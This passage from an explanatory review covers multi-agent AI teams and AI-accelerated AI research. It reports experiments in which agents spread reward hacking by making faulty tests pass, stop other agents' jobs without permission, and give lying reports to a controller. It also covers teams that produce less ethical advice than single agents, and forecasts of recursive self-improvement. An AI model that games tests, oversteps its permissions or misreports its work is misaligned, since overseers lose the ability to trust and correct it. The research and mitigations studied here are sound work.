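In the fourth environment, a single agent fulfilled the particular request about twice as often as a team did. All these teams could exchange messages. The teams sharing a budget scored only 7% and 2% when they could not.

Part of the gap comes from the agents' goals. Each team member received only its own user's request, but the score measured the result for the whole group. An agent that used the budget for its user's minor job might have served that user well and still lowered the score. The single agent received every request and could compare them.

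Agents in larger teams also tended to be less active. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took any action on the shared jobs, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen, so the number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. GPT and Qwen agents were more active, but they stopped or shrank others' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run.

A designated leader helped most with the shared budget. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Every version of this leader improved the result at every team size. Teams whose leader was told to rank jobs by value outperformed the single agent with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. This suggests that the teams without a leader lacked anyone responsible for setting priorities.

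When teams merged code, knowing the priorities mattered more than having a leader. Teams reached 97% of the best value when everyone knew the order of importance and the leader announced which change to drop. But Opus 5's agents did about as well without a leader if they knew the order.

In the fourth environment, a leader made almost no difference. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 trials, 47% succeeded if only a leader could place the order, compared with 46% if nothing changed. The trials had failed because agents could place an order before the software showed them new messages. The request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of trials, but was in that agent's context in only 47% to 67%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of the failed Opus 5 trials succeed.

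More communication did not always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they could not message each other (81% compared with 70%), probably because they could still leave notes in patients' records. In 80% of the cases where they failed to book a patient whose information had arrived in several calls, at least one agent had all the facts. Stricter instructions to book patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised the team's score to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. As Paliskara and colleagues conclude, the right remedy depends on the environment. A developer would have to find out why a team is failing before appointing a leader.

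### How cheating spreads

A shared record lets agents build on each other's work, as in the Fermat proofs, but it can also spread misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the experiments by recording their design and predictions in advance.

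Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test, which expected a wrong answer and so failed every correct program. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

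When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions from the previous round. Each submission was automatically labeled as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, apparently because a sentence in their instructions said that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members without it.

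Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, usually after seeing only one example, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment with GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%.

These rates depend heavily on the model. Five of the six main models came from OpenAI, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for 80% of the agents and for the 94% figure. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show that Claude models in general resist copying.

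### What rejecting the cheat changed

An accepted cheat gives other agents both a method that works and a sign that cheating is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed only its description in the record. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 96% of agents copied it. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, 68% still copied it. Removing the sign of approval therefore reduced the copying, but most of it continued.

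In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) also cheated. That rate is much lower than when agents saw an accepted cheat, but about five times the rate for agents working alone. A reviewer can therefore keep cheats out of the finished work but still leave them in the record for other agents to copy. Deleting rejected cheats from the record is an obvious remedy, but Vaid did not test it.

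Warnings worked well if they came early enough. When the record had no labels, a message from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. After a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. A note that an honest agent left in the record itself had almost no effect.

Starting agents afresh also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Subordinates that start each task with a fresh history may therefore be less likely to carry bad habits from one task to the next.

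### Cheating in networks of 256

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and nothing had a label. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. With warnings, it reached only 12%.

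The planted agent can't have caused most of the early cheating. In each network, about 21 of the 191 other agents (11%) cheated early, but only six could see the planted agent's code. Many agents probably cheated because they saw honest programs fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so the spread also depends on the task.

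Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether agents copy misconduct or arrive at it separately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents from OpenAI used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged an existing tendency more than it created one. Vaid's experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because they varied which records agents received, but every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

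Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, like those Cursor used to grade its databases. A sound proof checker offers stronger protection because it never accepts an invalid proof that other agents could then copy.

### Whether good conduct carries over to the team

Vaid's agents broke a rule that each of them had been given. A team can also do something its members would refuse to do individually, because no member considers the team's work as a whole. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution was harmful. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to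 treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 achieved more of the business goals than a single agent did, but followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude less closely. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single agent's 0.72. The single agent refused more often, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap in the scores from an automatic grader.

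The records of the runs suggest two reasons. The first is that the task was divided among agents. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered its ethics, while a subordinate with a narrow job, such as a financial projection, usually did not. In a bank, for example, one agent could work out which neighbourhoods are most profitable and another could set prices for each, without either noticing that the result discriminates against some borrowers.

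Poor communication was the other reason. Some consultants raised concerns by email, but others ignored these consultants and then stopped including them. In the software team, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking for conflicts. Simple forms of extra review did not close the gap.

Using better-behaved models sometimes narrows the gap between a team and a single model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy shrank from 0.48 to 0.05, and the gap in the sepsis task almost disappeared. In the news task, the newer model recommended less misinformation both alone and in a team, but the gap between team and single model stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT models. So good conduct by each member doesn't guarantee good conduct by the team, but teams don't always behave worse than single models. Developers have to test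 the team itself, and a rule that applies to the whole job has to appear in the instructions for every piece.

### What a controller can learn from reports

A controller that reads only summaries can notice when they contradict each other. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The agent had no warning that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually conflict with an honest report. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

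This works only if the reports overlap. When each subordinate covers separate material, as in the most efficient division of the work, no other report can contradict a false one. Agreement can also be misleading if subordinates tend to make the same errors. In a hidden-profile task, the lone dissenter may have the deciding fact, so learning to distrust outliers can lead to the wrong answer.

People have similar trouble when they supervise from an agent's account of its work. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with a programming agent. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. The questions could have more than one reasonable answer, so these choices weren't necessarily mistakes, but the agent's preference clearly influenced them. The study did not test AI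 controllers, which may be more or less easily influenced.

Reading the work itself exposes far more cheating than reading a report of test results. Vaid's reviewer read the code and caught all but one of 172 cheats, whereas a controller told only that "all visible tests pass" would have had no reason to object to any of them. But a controller that reads everything loses the main benefit of separate context windows. It could instead inspect a sample, at the risk of missing the cheat. Separate reviewers, each with its own context window, could read the rest, as long as they examine the work and don't just rerun the tests.

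## AI teams doing AI research, where results could make the next team more capable

AI research is the main case in which a team's capability could compound in the strict sense. If a team finds a better way to train models, the next model can fill every position on the next team. Proving a theorem, by contrast, makes a team's members no better at mathematics, apart from a few lemmas they can reuse. Iterated amplification would feed a team's capability back into the model by training it to imitate its own team, whereas an AI research team produces better methods, data or software for building the next model.

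### A feedback equation for research

Economists who study research often use an equation that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s. Let $A$ be the level of technology, which here means how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let $L$ be the number of researchers, human or AI. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$g = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ depends on how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At $\lambda = 0.5$ they are only 1.4 times as fast, because many of them try the same things. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. At $\beta = 0.5$, growth halves every time $A$ quadruples, unless more researchers make up for it.

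A company can add human researchers only as fast as it can hire them. With AI researchers, $L$ can grow with $A$. Suppose doubling $A$ also doubles the research that AI systems can do on the same chips. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows if it is smaller. The table shows how long each doubling of $A$ takes when $\beta = 0.5$ and the first doubling takes a year.

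| Doubling of $A$ | Little duplication ($\lambda = 0.8$) | Heavy duplication ($\lambda = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| First ten together | 4.7 years | 30 years |

Both columns assume that ideas get harder to find at the same rate, so duplication alone determines whether progress accelerates. Nobody knows the value of $\lambda$ for AI researchers. If four agents are twice as fast as one, as Brown reported for some benchmarks, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and growth in this example would stay constant. But those benchmarks were not research projects, and copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, which could lower $\lambda$. A shared record of what other agents have tried could raise it.

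Duplication is also why making a researcher faster helps more than adding researchers. A team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares a tenfold gain in research labour to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring any number of people.

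### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might share blind spots with the models whose work they rated.

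If people did as much research as before and Claude's 26% share of the work was additional, the total amount of research rose by a factor of $1/0.74$, or about 1.35. That would amount to having a larger workforce, but it would not show that the workforce was getting better at improving itself. The real gain could be larger, because the 26% leaves out Claude's help with work that people led.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The trend is steep but covers a short period, and the last tasks to automate may well be the hardest.

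Output figures have a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A test of research judgement is more informative. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

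METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how AI affects the pace of AI progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and examined an index that combines the company's models' scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

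Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*: Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. Each company's pace of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise attributed acceleration in three of four measures to reasoning models. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks that AI is now the main factor.

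### The fall in pretraining loss at OpenAI

During pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss and proposed the loss as a shared measure of progress for AI companies.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

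The ratio is so large partly because earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through later stages of training. Lorica (2026) gives the example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* of GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

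The sudden fall in loss may have nothing to do with AI systems doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the rapid fall should end when the backlog runs out, whereas compounding would keep the loss falling quickly or make it fall faster. Too little time has passed since February to tell.

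It is also unclear how much the fall in loss has improved the finished models' capabilities. Two capability indexes show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that a difference in how well models use extra output tokens explains this gap.

### How much of this to credit to teams

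Anthropic's 26%, the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss, and METR's 80% don't show how much teamwork contributed. Anthropic's figure combines everything Claude led, whether one agent did the work or a hundred. OpenAI's loss measures how well a single model predicts text, not who found the methods behind it or how they worked together. METR's figure covers all help from AI.

The limited evidence points mainly to better single models. Claude's improvement at choosing the next research step reflects one model's better judgement, and Brown gave the multi-agent method less than a tenth of the credit even for the Navier–Stokes proof. Teams can still help with machine-learning work. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, two agents working together gained much more than one agent given twice the time. But nobody used those agents' results to build a better model for a second round, so the experiment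 didn't test whether the gains compound.

A company with thousands of capable agents can also run them in parallel without teamwork. Doing so raises $L$ in the feedback equation, while how the agents share their findings affects $\lambda$. None of the published figures separates these two effects.

### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, repeatedly moved its forecasts earlier in 2026. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

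The group's timelines shortened slightly further in the summer, then much more on November 10 in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's forecasters now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress a great deal. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

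Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, explains why a doubling of progress would be such strong evidence. A model's capability depends on both its training compute and its training methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is right if methods previously supplied between half and two thirds of progress.

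Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the speed-up in methods at two to three times, which would require four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour multiple today may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times. If better models keep raising that gain, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

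Brown expects a large acceleration but doubts that research will become a hundred times as fast overnight. Brown's main reason, as 许 reports, is that many training runs and experiments must happen one after another. A researcher who needs one run's result to design the next can't start both at once, however many agents are available. Brown considered a threefold acceleration enormous, but did not rule out that it could be as low as 50% or as high as tenfold.

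John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, gave another reason for caution in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He said that models write far more code than people, but research still stalls where their judgement is weak or they can't check their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides some support from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, benchmark extrapolations predict that models can handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observed, and 41 times as long as Google did.

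Ege Erdil doubts the short forecasts more strongly. In a November 27 debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil has long argued that AI progress depends heavily on computing power and experiments, which extra research labour can't easily replace.

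### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Everyone in this debate expects AI systems to do much more research. The main disagreement is over how much faster progress becomes when the amount of thinking grows a great deal but the computing power for experiments does not.

Let $L$ and $K$ be research labour and experimental computing power, each as a multiple of its present level. Cotra's assumption gives a research speed of $\sqrt{LK}$, so with $K$ fixed at 1, labour always helps, though less and less. Brown's point about waiting suggests something closer to Amdahl's law. If a third of research time goes to experiments that nobody can shorten, the speed is

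$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3L}}$$

which can never exceed 3. Ten times as much labour gives a speed-up of 3.2 under Cotra's assumption and 2.5 under this one, so the two are hard to tell apart. With a hundred times as much labour, the speed-ups are 10 and 2.9.

For this reason, the acceleration so far can't settle the question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. If AI labour has already doubled the speed of progress, computing power can't have been a strict limit on research all along. But it could still become one a little later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

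The need for experiments can also undo the acceleration in the feedback equation. If experiments matter as much as labour and the computing power available for them stays fixed, the exponent on labour halves. In the case with little duplication, it falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which is below the $\beta$ of 0.5, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. To restore the acceleration, a company would need more chips or agents that get more out of each experiment, or the difficulty of finding new ideas would have to rise more slowly.

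Agents might get more out of each experiment by choosing experiments better, finding errors before a run starts, or learning from small runs what used to require large ones. Patel asked Brown how much slower progress would be with a hundredth of the computing power but the smartest people in the world. Brown expected it to be noticeably slower, but nowhere near a hundred times slower. So even Brown thinks skilled researchers can make up for a good deal of missing computing power.

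*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that save little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Agents without access to large runs may miss these methods or be unable to use them. Davidson believes the effect is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress, and asks companies to publish the data that would show how large it is.

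Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A large team of agents can collect and filter data in parallel, but it still needs a training run to find out whether the new data helps.

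Charlie O'Neill, another participant in Patel's September debate, said progress is also limited by how far present methods are from the best possible ones. If they are already close, even a million AI researchers will find little to improve.

### Measurements that would show compounding

Most of the published figures would rise whether AI had given companies a workforce that kept improving itself or just a larger one. Tracking the pace of progress over several generations of models would better distinguish the two.

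| Measurement | If AI is only a larger workforce | If capability compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Code written, number of agents, share of work that AI leads | Rises | Rises |
| Pace of progress with a fixed number of agents and fixed computing power | Slows as ideas get harder to find | Holds steady or rises, because each agent gets better |
| Improvement that successive models find on the same research task and budget | Stays about the same | Grows from one model to the next |
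| Research group that has to keep using an older model | Keeps up if it gets enough agents | Falls further behind with each new model |

Successive models could also improve because companies spend more on training them. To test whether the agents' research was responsible, a company could train two versions of its next model with the same computing power, one with the methods its agents had found and one without. It would then give both the same research task. If the version with the agents' methods finds better improvements, and its lead grows when the company repeats the process, the gains are compounding.

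To show that teamwork compounds, researchers would also need to compare two lines of models, one developed by a team of agents and the other by agents that never communicated but had the same number of tokens and experiments. The team's line would have to increase its lead with each round. This would be very expensive with the largest models, but a laboratory could run several rounds with small ones, as Christiano and colleagues did for iterated amplification.
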